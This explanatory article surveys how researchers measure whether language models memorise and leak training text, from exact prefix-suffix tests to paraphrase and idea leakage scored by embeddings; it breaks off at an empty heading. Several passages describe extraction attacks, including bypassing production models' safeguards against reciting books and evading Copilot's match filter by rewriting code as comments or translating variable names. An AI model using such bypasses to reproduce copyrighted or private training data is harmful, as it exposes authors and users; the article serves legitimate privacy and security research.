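# Measuring whether language models memorise and leak ideas rather than exact text

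## How word-for-word memorisation is tested

A language model has memorised a passage from its training text when it has stored that passage in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Models mostly learn general patterns of language and fact, but a suitable prompt can make them repeat some passages word for word. Those passages can include private details or copyrighted prose, so researchers have measured memorisation for years, and courts now ask about it. Researchers almost always measure it by looking for matching words. Testing whether a model also reveals a text's content in different words is a separate problem, and the methods for it are much less settled.

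Suppose a researcher types an unpublished idea for a proof into a chatbot and asks for comments. The chatbot's company later trains a new model on text that includes the conversation. When a stranger asks the new model about the same problem, it gives the same idea without repeating any of the researcher's sentences. The model may have drawn on the conversation, or it may have reached the idea from published work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked OpenAI a question of this kind in September 2026, as Willison reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The standard tests of memorisation would find nothing in the new model's answer, because they look for matching text.

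### Training and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Post-training turns this text-completer into an assistant. It usually combines fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate well. Models can memorise text during post-training too. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes experiments in which code models mostly retained text memorised during fine-tuning after later reinforcement learning. The experiments gave little sign that models memorise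 the data used in reinforcement learning itself.

To produce text, the system also needs a rule for picking a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A temperature setting raises or lowers the chance of drawing unlikely tokens, and top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. Many deployed chatbots use sampling, so the same question can get different answers.

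### The prefix and suffix test

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates memorisation, a fact about the model, from extraction, a fact about its output: the model actually produces the stored text. Nobody can simply read passages off the weights, so researchers mostly measure memorisation by trying to extract them. The standard procedure, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe it in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), has four steps:

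1. Choose a 100-token passage from the training data.
2. Cut it into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50 tokens.
3. Give the model the prefix and let it continue for 50 tokens, usually with greedy decoding.
4. Compare the continuation with the suffix. If every token matches, the passage counts as extracted.

Suppose the test passage is the last sentence of *The Great Gatsby*, though real test passages are much longer. The prefix is "So we beat on, boats against the current," and the suffix is "borne back ceaselessly into the past." The model passes only if it continues the prefix with exactly those last six words. If it writes "carried" instead of "borne", it fails, just as it would if it continued with unrelated text.

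Studies use different lengths for the prompt and the continuation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens for each, and questions whether requiring such a strict match is a robust way to define memorisation. Repeating the test on many random passages gives a memorisation rate. Some earlier estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) put it between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. These rates tend to be too low, because a model may have memorised a passage that the test fails to extract.

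A successful extraction is good evidence of memorisation only if the suffix is long, because a capable model can finish a short phrase correctly just by knowing English. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 comparable passages from entries written later. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage whose text had probably been in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but ideas have no equivalent length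 threshold.

The prompt must also not reveal the text being tested, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence from the prompt by following instructions, without having memorised it.

A passage that passes the four-step test is *discoverably* memorised. The tester already has the text and prompts the model with its true beginning. A passage is *extractably* memorised if someone without access to the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model output it exactly. This definition comes from Nasr and colleagues (2023), and Xiong and colleagues repeat it. Extractable memorisation is closer to the researcher's situation, since the stranger who asks about the proof has no part of the original conversation.

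### Asking more than once

A test based on greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no result and can miss memorised text that the model would produce under sampling. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right but ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token, and the output never returned to the correct text. With top-k sampling, the same model produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

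Hayes and colleagues therefore define (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage qualifies if the model, given the prefix, produces the exact suffix at least once in n samples with probability p or more. If one sample succeeds with probability q, then n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the condition becomes

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

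A passage with q = 1% has a 1% chance of appearing in a single sample. The chance of it appearing at least once is 63% over 100 samples, 95% over 300, and more than 99% over 500.

Testers who can see the model's probabilities don't need to draw samples. They feed in the whole passage and multiply the probabilities the model gives to each suffix token to get the probability of the whole suffix. This product shrinks quickly as tokens are added, so even 1% is exceptional. A model that gave every token a 90% chance would produce a particular 50-token suffix only about 0.5% of the time.

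A model can also have memorised a passage that nobody could realistically extract from it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a book that the same author published after Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B was trained. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of the older book higher probabilities than anything in the new one, excluding quotations of older material. But passages covering only 12.3% of the older book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that is both memorised and realistic to extract.

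Text placed before the prefix also affects the result. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored 50,000 web passages on three open models, first with the prefix alone and then with a related or an unrelated document in front of it. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable with or without the added document. Passages near the threshold changed status, and more often stopped being extractable than became extractable. A test that uses the prefix alone is therefore only a rough guide to what a deployed chatbot would reproduce, because the chatbot's prompt often also contains instructions and retrieved documents.

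### Scoring near misses

Exact matching treats one changed word as a complete failure, so researchers also use graded scores. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Counted in words, the distance between "borne back ceaselessly into the past" and "carried back ceaselessly into the past" is 1. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), 1.42% of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B under exact matching, and 2.57% did when a few edits were allowed.

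ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into one score between 0 and 1. The phrase "borne ever back into the past" shares five words in order with the six-word original. Both fractions are 5/6, so the score is 0.83.

The continuation "swept without rest towards vanished years" keeps the sense of Fitzgerald's phrase but none of its words. Its edit distance from the phrase is 6, the maximum for two six-word texts, and its ROUGE-L score is 0, the same scores that an unrelated six-word text could get.

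The usual workaround is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is commonly the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the original phrase gets (3, 4), the paraphrase (4, 3) and the tax phrase (4, −3), the paraphrase scores 24/25, or 0.96, against the original, and the tax phrase scores 0. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites work arguing that such scores reveal leakage that string comparison misses.

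Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data, and it doesn't require the model to generate any text. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability, and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

### Books recovered from open and production models

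Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2 in 2021, and showed in 2023 that models reproduce more memorised text when prompted with longer prefixes. Since 2025, researchers have moved on to testing whether models memorise whole books.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They slid a 100-token window along each book and computed the probability that a model, given the start of the window, would produce the rest (the suffix) word for word. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Its average extraction rate over random passages from Books3, a pirated collection in its training data, was only about 0.6%, but memorisation varied widely between books. Suffixes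 with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter novel and less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The team regenerated almost the entire Harry Potter book, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1, by starting from the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. D" and feeding the model's output back to it. They intervened only when the model tried to stop, by supplying a chapter heading.

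Repetition in the training data explains part of this unevenness. Xiong and colleagues report that removing duplicates made models output about ten times less memorised text in one experiment, and that models seldom memorise passages that appear rarely. A model would therefore be unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of notes that a researcher typed into a chatbot once.

Production models, the ones that companies run behind their own interfaces, are harder to test. They tend to answer a prompt where a plain text-completer would continue it, and they carry safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four of them the opening words of a book with an instruction to continue verbatim, then asked repeatedly for more. They counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter novel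 were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest block, in words | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

Each row is a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. Attempts to recover a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, failed at the first step, as expected.

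The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper, who co-wrote several of the studies above, objects that this figure counts runs of as few as five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and that each prompt contained a detailed plot summary of the target passage. A model that receives the names, the events and their order can match short runs of the original by chance. By the same measure, GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the paper itself describes as near-zero extraction. The paper's longest unbroken matches, up to about 460 words, are too long to be chance matches of this kind. The 85–90% figure needs a comparison with books published after training, which the paper lacks.

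### Same content, different words

Ahmed and colleagues report one run with a score of exactly zero, GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, but the output still retold the book's opening scene, in which a pale shape slips between the trees and Ser Waymar faces the Others with his sword while Will looks on. The team noticed plot elements, themes and character names from the target books in the unmatched text from all four models. It picked its sample passages from random points in the output and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

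The retelling is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 memorised the novel itself, because the prompt contained the start of the novel and summaries of its plot are all over the web. The score of zero is no evidence that it didn't, because the test counts matching words, so a paraphrase scores the same as text on an unrelated subject. The stranger's answer about the proof would also score zero, even though it contains the researcher's complete idea, because every sentence is new.

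## What it means to memorise or leak a concept

An output can share many things with a source besides its exact words. Take this invented entry from an observatory's private logbook:

> On the night of 9 January the clock at Varnholm lost forty seconds. Marta Lind opened the case, found that frost had thickened the oil, and warmed it with a lamp until the clock kept correct time. The next morning she ordered a second clock that gained time in the cold, and from then on she told the time by averaging the two.

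A model trained on the logbook could match it at any of six levels:

| Level | Example output | What it shares with the logbook |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim | On the night of 9 January the clock at Varnholm lost 40 seconds. Marta Lind opened the case and found that frost had thickened the oil. | Almost all the wording |
| Paraphrase | Varnholm's timepiece fell forty seconds behind overnight on January 9th. When Lind looked inside, the cold had made the lubricant stiff. | The content of each sentence |
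| Structure or template | On the morning of 2 June the crane at Solvik dropped three crates. Piet Aas climbed the mast, saw that salt had eaten the cable, and bound it with wire until the crane held. | The sentence pattern, with different content |
| Sequence of events | A ship's navigator finds her chronometer slow after a freezing night, thaws its oil over a candle, and sends for a second one that runs fast in the cold. | The events and their order, in a new setting |
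| Single fact | The Varnholm clock once lost forty seconds in a night. | One detail |
| Idea or method | If a sensor reads low in the cold, pair it with one that reads high in the cold and average the two. | The principle, applied to another instrument |

The prefix and suffix test would catch only the near-verbatim output, and only if it allowed some edits. The other five depart from the logbook in different ways, not just to different degrees. The template output keeps its form but not its content, while the paraphrase does the reverse. The outputs also differ in how much they reveal about the model's training. Nobody could work out that a clock at Varnholm lost forty seconds, so a model that states this has probably seen the logbook or a copy of it. The advice about sensors is much weaker evidence, because clockmakers have been cancelling one temperature error against another since the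 eighteenth century.

Templates complicate even word-for-word tests, because a model can reproduce a passage without recalling it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes models that rebuild predictable boilerplate by following a general pattern and filling in the gaps. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, use the term "stylistic memorisation" for output that resembles a training text in formatting or favourite phrases but differs from it in meaning.

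A tester would break the logbook into content units, the smallest pieces of meaning to check, such as the forty-second loss, the thickened oil, the lamp and the pairing of the clocks. Some of these are facts and some are ideas, but the two are not always easy to separate. In *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the example of photosynthesis, whose steps are a biological fact but also form a sequence, like an algorithm. For an idea with several parts, they suggest giving the model all the parts but one and checking whether it supplies the missing part. A tester could describe the slow clock, the oil and the lamp, and ask what Lind ordered the next morning. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a correct answer might come from the model's general abilities.

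### Verbatim, paraphrase and idea

*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022) takes three categories from research on plagiarism. Verbatim plagiarism copies words exactly. Paraphrase plagiarism replaces words with synonyms, reorders them, or translates a text into another language and back. Idea plagiarism condenses the main content of a passage into fewer sentences, or expands it into more.

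The team looked for all three in text generated by GPT-2. For each generated text, a search engine retrieved the ten most similar training documents, and a plagiarism detector checked them for matching passages. One of the models was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on research articles about COVID-19. Among 10,000 of its outputs, produced with top-k sampling, the detector found 46 with verbatim matches to those articles, 548 with paraphrases and 485 with idea matches. Lee and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because the detector found only 41% and 30% of the idea plagiarism in two labelled test sets.

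These counts measure overlap, which can have causes other than memorisation of the matching article. In one paraphrase, the model wrote that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension raise the risk of severe COVID-19. Many articles on COVID-19 make that point, so the model could have learned it from any of them. The COVID-19 articles were also more than twice as similar to one another as the documents in the study's other two fine-tuning sets. When the team removed some of the most similar articles and trained the model again, it produced fewer paraphrase and idea matches under top-k sampling.

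"Idea" also has a narrow meaning in this taxonomy. A two-line summary of the Varnholm entry would count as idea plagiarism. The advice about sensors might well not, because it contains the method but none of the story. Yet a researcher who fears that a chatbot has passed on an unpublished proof cares about the method.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, applied the same three categories to models fine-tuned for particular tasks. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training text and compared its output only with the withheld remainders of the training texts. This keeps the tester from mistaking a summary of the prompt for memorisation. In their example, the prompt is a patient's message to a doctor, cut off just after the patient says they are 20. If the model adds the patient's height and weight, which were in the withheld part,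 the output counts as idea memorisation. If it writes that a 20-year-old woman has felt unwell for a month, the output counts as a summary.

That second output is ambiguous because the prompt never gives the patient's sex. The withheld part mentions a pregnancy, so the model may have memorised that the patient was a woman. But it would also get her sex right by chance about half the time, and a tester can't tell from the output alone which happened.

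Zeng and colleagues also ran their test on T5-base, a small model from Google, before fine-tuning. On medical conversations, the share of outputs with idea matches was 1.04% before fine-tuning and 1.41% after it. On news articles, it was 0.66% before and 0.65% after. So only about a quarter of the idea matches in the medical data, and none in the news data, point to an effect of fine-tuning. The rest may come from text that T5 had already seen in pre-training, or from the ordinary resemblance between two texts on the same subject. But fine-tuning clearly did make the model reveal patients' messages in other words, since the share of outputs with paraphrases on the medical data rose from 0.53% to 6.84%, counting both the detector's confident and less confident matches.

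### Three conditions for memorisation

Researchers have no universally accepted definition of memorisation, as Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, observe. The working definition below is a synthesis of existing accounts, none of which states it in this form. A model has memorised a content unit from a source if:

1. its output expresses the content unit, in whatever words;
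2. neither the prompt nor common knowledge supplied it;
3. the model would have been clearly less likely to express it had the source been absent from its training data.

Memorisation needs all three conditions. Lee and colleagues' categories cover only expression, and Zeng and colleagues add a check on the prompt. The third condition, a comparison with a model that never saw the source, comes from counterfactual memorisation, one of the definitions that Xiong and colleagues list. It is the hardest to test because it requires a control model, which is a comparable model trained without the source.

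Concept leakage also requires that the output disclose the content to someone who didn't have it and wasn't entitled to it. If a model repeats the Varnholm entry to Marta Lind, it has memorised the entry but not leaked it. A tester can't determine who is entitled to the content by studying the model, because that depends on agreements, privacy rules and expectations outside it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that an emergency service's phone number has the same form as a private one. A model that has memorised both leaks only when it gives out the private number.

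A model that leaks an idea can cause harm even if it doesn't copy a sentence. Hartmann and colleagues describe a user who explores a patentable idea with a chatbot whose provider trains on conversations. If a later model reveals the idea to other users, that disclosure could count as prior art. The invention would then no longer be new, which could block the patent in many jurisdictions. Copyright is a separate question because it generally protects how an idea is expressed, not the idea itself.

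Some equally unwelcome disclosures fall outside the definition. If a chatbot shows one user's file to another because of a storage fault, that breaches confidentiality, but the file's content was never in the model's training data. Information that was already public is another borderline case. Lee and colleagues found that nearly 28% of the 1,193 matching sequences from GPT-2 contained a location and a person's full name, all of it already on the web. Repeating such details can still hurt someone, particularly if the model drops the context. Hartmann and colleagues mention the risk that a model attributes an offensive view to a person who expressed it ironically. Under this definition, though, such an output isn't a leak if the recipient was free to read the original.

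### Testing the conditions on hard cases

A woman writes in an online diary that she hid her father's medals behind the boiler before her brother came to value the house. The provider trains a model on the diary, and the model later tells a stranger where she hid the medals and from whom. The output shares no phrase with the diary, but the model has still memorised and leaked the fact. The output expresses the fact, the stranger's question didn't contain it, and a model trained without the diary could hardly have produced it. Satvaty and colleagues give a similar example, in which a training text states John Smith's phone number and the model writes a new sentence where somebody calls Smith and dials that number.

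An output stating only that the woman found her father's death hard would also express something in the diary, but any model could have produced it without training on the diary. So how specific a content unit is matters more than how closely the wording follows the source.

Translating a passage changes almost every word but keeps almost every content unit, so a translated passage can meet all three conditions while scoring close to zero on word matching. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' knowledge of books survives a change of language. Models were given excerpts newly translated into languages for which the training data probably held no translation of the book. GPT-4o named the author and title for 69% of the excerpts but filled in only 6% of the masked character names. The model could connect the translated text with the book, but recognising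 a book takes far less stored detail than supplying a missing name.

A researcher's unpublished notes prove a theorem by induction, the only approach that most mathematicians would try. A model trained on the notes gives the same proof, even though the prompt didn't contain the idea. The match is weak evidence of memorisation, because a capable model would probably have found the proof anyway. Such evidence gets weaker as models get better at mathematics. An unnecessary step or a mistake that also occurs in the notes would be much stronger evidence.

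A model can derive facts as well as proofs. In an example from Hartmann and colleagues, one document says that A is a student of B, and another says that B is a professor at university X. The model can then answer correctly that A studies at X, although no document says so.

The definition undercounts memorisation wherever the content was easy to reach by another route. A model might have recalled the proof from the notes, even though it would also have found the proof without them. The control model would give the same proof, so the definition would class the output as independent derivation. The alternative is to count every match as memorisation, but that would include natural proofs that the model found on its own.

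*A fact in a thousand documents.* Suppose a thousand web pages give 1932 as the year a certain bridge opened. The model knows the date only because of its training data, but deleting any one page would make no difference, so it hasn't memorised the date from that page. The date is also common knowledge. The case is harder when a thousand pages all repeat one stolen memo. The sensible comparison is then with a model that saw neither the memo nor any of the copies. Hartmann and colleagues suggest a similar test for facts in general, which is to remove every occurrence of the fact from the training data and see whether the model still knows it.

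Removing every occurrence is difficult even when the tester is looking for exact words. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word from their first halves. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some sequences followed patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the sequence itself. With much stricter filters, the models completed about 1%. A control model is reliable only if the search for copies is thorough, and semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words, are harder to find than the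 near-copies that the first deletion missed.

A prompt may already contain the idea being tested for. If a user asks whether a proof should work by induction on the number of faces, and the model agrees and writes out the induction, the model has expressed the idea, but the idea came from the user. Checking the prompt is worth a separate condition, even though a control model would probably give the same answer, because anyone can read a prompt and very few people can train a control model. Studies of word-for-word memorisation apply a similar rule. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) discard any prompt that already contains the first eight tokens of the text they are testing for. Ideas are harder to screen out, because naming the right lemma can be enough to give away a proof.

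A model can leak an idea by revealing only which of two approaches works. Suppose a laboratory spends a year establishing that only one of two published catalyst designs works at scale. A competitor asks a chatbot which design to try, and it names the right one. That answer may save the competitor a year's work and still be hard to prove as a leak. The prompt supplied both designs, so the only content unit the answer adds is the choice between them, which is about one bit of information. A model that guessed would be right half the time. If a model trained on the laboratory's records would always choose correctly, one correct answer only doubles the odds that the model saw the records. Stronger evidence requires a run of independent questions, since the chance of guessing ten out of ten correctly is 1 in 1,024. Even this calculation overstates the evidence if general chemistry favours one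 design, because a control model would then beat chance too.

### Whether recited text and remembered ideas can be separated

Huang and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that reciting a passage and conveying its content are separate inside the model, even though the table of levels suggests a border between them.

They started from partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. They continued training a control model on the next stretch of the original data, and a treatment model on the same data with new sequences inserted at regular intervals. The team took these sequences from web content published after the original data had been collected, and also made versions with the tokens shuffled. Any difference between the two models must therefore come from the inserted sequences.

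The team first sorted by hand the passages that a model appears to have memorised after training on them only once or a few times. About 54% were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and 21% were variants of text that occurs elsewhere with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% followed patterns such as numbered lists, and the remaining 8% combined several common patterns. In many cases, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could already produce it, or something very close. When the team inserted a new sequence just once, the models reproduced less of it when the batch (the set of training examples processed together) was larger. At the largest batch size tested, 128, the biggest model (6.9 billion parameters) reproduced at most about 12 tokens. Pythia's original pre-training used batches of 1,024.

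They then examined what happens inside a model as it recites. At each step, they replaced the model's internal state for one token of the prompt, at one layer, with the state from an unrelated text. If the next recited token changed, it depended on the replaced state. Only some recited tokens depended on the prompt in this way, while others depended on grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. Those that relied on the prompt mostly relied on the model's middle layers, where its states represent more abstract features than individual words. Consistent with this, the model sometimes recited the same text after a word in the prompt was replaced with a synonym.

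In a further experiment comparing the treatment and control models, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of the recited tokens, although it had never seen the sequences. For the other tokens, copying internal states from the treatment model into the control model could make it produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but no more. At most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control model's own components did the processing at that layer.

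Huang and colleagues conclude that a model might store abstract information about part of a passage and rebuild the wording token by token, using its general knowledge of language. If so, a recitation and a close paraphrase could start from much the same stored information. Blocking the exact words would then leave the content in place. Two results fit this prediction:

- Huang and colleagues tested methods for making a small model unlearn a memorised passage. For two of the three methods, 22% of the passages were still fully extractable with the original prompts. With slightly altered prompts, the figure was 56%.
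- *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports an attempt to steer Pythia 2.8B away from exact recitation. At one setting, exact copying fell, but the share of outputs close to the original in embedding similarity without reproducing it exactly rose from 0.307 to 0.356. The paper warns that the score alone can't distinguish leaked content from legitimate similarity.

The evidence doesn't establish that verbatim and concept memorisation are the same. Huang and colleagues scored only exact wording and never tested whether the abstract states contain a fact, a plot or an idea. The models also memorised parts of the shuffled sequences, which have no meaning to reconstruct, so some recitation must work differently. A few layers differed considerably between the treatment and control models and probably do store memorised text. Most of the work on internal states used a model with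 only 160 million parameters, from a single model family. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the training conditions that produce verbatim memorisation may also differ from those that help a model learn facts.

Other researchers have found recitation easier to isolate. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites an experiment by Menta and colleagues in which switching off attention blocks (the components that relate tokens to one another) in a model's highest layers reduced recitation and preserved performance. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads (smaller units within those blocks) suppresses recitation in two Pythia models and GPT-2 XL. These findings may be compatible with the earlier ones, because *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests that a small circuit controls when a model uses memorised text,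 while the text is stored across the whole model. Disabling the circuit would then stop the recitation without removing the stored content. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* can't rule this out, because it measures memorisation by counting exact matches, which would miss paraphrases.

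## Scoring whether two texts carry the same content

A model meets the first condition for memorisation when its output expresses the content unit, whatever the wording. To test this on thousands of outputs, researchers need a score that stays high when only the wording changes and falls when the content changes. Word-matching scores fall when the wording changes, even if the content is the same, and most alternatives have trouble detecting changes in content.

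### What a word filter lets through

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match public code. In 2022 this filter stopped outputs that shared roughly 150 characters with a training example. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested the filter on a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly computes an inverse square root. Copilot did not complete the function when given its opening lines. When the team turned those lines into comments, or translated the variable names into French, Copilot wrote out the rest. In the French version, the variable "threehalfs" became "trois_moitie", but the calculation was the same.

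GitHub hasn't published the details of its filter, so the team built a stricter one, called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to pick another. The team ran it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and loaded it with every ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in the models' training data.

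With the MemFree filter switched on, models still reproduced training passages with small changes, even without any tricks in the prompt. A model would misspell a word, change the spacing or write "&" for "and", then continue the passage, because changing one token in ten is enough to pass the filter. The outputs scored around 0.6 against the original on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share.

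Ippolito and colleagues also counted memorised passages in unfiltered models again, accepting any output with a BLEU score above 0.75. In the worst case, they found twice as many as with exact matching. They chose 0.75 by reading examples, and they warn that it may miss some memorised passages and include others that a human reader might not regard as copies.

Most of these changes are shallow. Replacing "and" with "&", for example, leaves almost all of a text's words unchanged, and edit distance would easily detect the copy. The study is good evidence that exact matching misses near-copies, but much weaker evidence about ideas, because nearly all its examples keep the original sentences or lines of code.

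### Matching by embedding

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) dropped word matching altogether in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They wanted to know whether a model leaks the examples its developer used to improve particular skills, such as mathematics or following instructions. Companies often guard these examples closely. A maths problem with slightly different numbers is about as useful to a competitor training on it as the original, so the team needed a score that would treat the two as the same.

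They worked mainly with OLMo 2 13B, because its developer has published the 939,000 examples used for fine-tuning. Their prompt contained only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat. These markers had appeared only in post-training, and the model responded by writing a user's question and answering it. The team sampled up to a million such outputs at temperature 1. They used a Google embedding model to convert each output and each fine-tuning example into a vector, then matched each output with the most similar example.

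In the paper's main illustration, the model wrote a multiple-choice problem asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The nearest training example asks the same question and has the same correct answer, 5184, as option E. The other four options differ, and so do a few words around the explanation. The embedding similarity is 0.986. The paper compares this with a normalised edit distance,

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text),

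which gives only 0.699.

Barbero and colleagues counted an output as memorised if its embedding similarity was above 0.95. For edit distance they used a threshold of 0.9, as Google did in its report on Gemini 2.5. Among 100,000 outputs, memorisation looked negligible by edit distance but was common by embedding similarity. The researchers estimate that word matching undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold. They also found that edit distance gives consistently lower scores to longer outputs, which have more room for trivial differences.

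#### Reinforcement learning and retraining

The survey by Xiong and colleagues found little sign that models memorise the data used in reinforcement learning. But Barbero's team studied 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public maths problems, and found some training questions reproduced word for word, including one that asks for the quotient of two polynomials. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't explicitly aim to make the question's text more probable.

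They then compared the probability of each training question before and after the reinforcement learning. Many had become more probable, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which rules out the possibility that those questions were equally probable all along. But the team didn't make the same comparison for similar questions outside the training set. Training on thousands of maths problems in one style could make any question in that style more probable, so only a larger rise for the training questions than for similar ones would show memorisation.

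The team also used the extracted data to train other models. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B once on the original examples and once on about 930,000 filtered outputs from their extraction. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on school-level word problems (78.5% against 73.8%) and lower on competition mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and instruction following (50.3% against 66.2%). Most of the other scores were close. A similar experiment with reinforcement learning, using 57,000 extracted problems, also recovered most of the original performance.

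These results matter to companies that want to protect their training data, because a competitor can get much of the data's benefit from the model's outputs. The results are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that had learned to write good, entirely new problems would also produce useful training data.

### What a high similarity score means

The paper's appendix prints outputs beside their nearest training examples. It is unusually helpful, because a reader can see what the scores reward:

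| Similarity | Output | Nearest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | The price of a sari after two discounts, with the wrong result, 324 | The same question, with the right result, 342 |
| 0.97 | Instructions for rounding numbers to powers of two, applied to one list | Nearly the same instructions, applied to a different list |
| 0.95 | Five simple equations, introduced by phrases such as "Solve this plz" | Equations with the same introductions and different numbers |
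| 0.94 | How many people shared a pizza of 16 slices, with 4 left over? | How many friends shared a pizza of 24 slices, with 8 left over? |
| 0.90 | The cost of renting a car for a week, including mileage | The cost of renting a car for six days, including insurance and a repair |
| 0.85 | The number of days between the start and end of a class project | The hours that a professor needs to review students' projects |

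Texts with little in common can still score high on this scale. The last pair shares little beyond a professor and some projects, yet it scores 0.85. A cut-off of 0.95 is therefore less demanding than it looks, because nearly all the useful variation in scores falls between 0.85 and 1.

The score is also insensitive to small details that matter. The sari problem gets 0.98 even though the model's answer is wrong. That error hardly matters in a maths exercise, but swapping two digits makes a leaked telephone number useless, and relying on the wrong lemma makes a proof invalid.

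The equations' odd introductions are good evidence that the model trained on that family of examples, because few people would independently write "Solve this plz" in the same series of problems. But the output reveals the template but none of the numbers, so whether it counts as a leak depends on the content unit under test. The score of 0.95 doesn't show which part of the text matched.

In the 12³ problem, both explanations write 6⁴ as "64", apparently because the exponent's formatting was lost. This shared error is the strongest evidence in the example, but the similarity score doesn't single it out. A model working out the problem itself would be unlikely to make the same error. The error doesn't identify the source, though, because the model may also have seen the problem in pre-training. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was more likely to have memorised examples that resembled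 texts from earlier stages of training.

#### Setting the threshold

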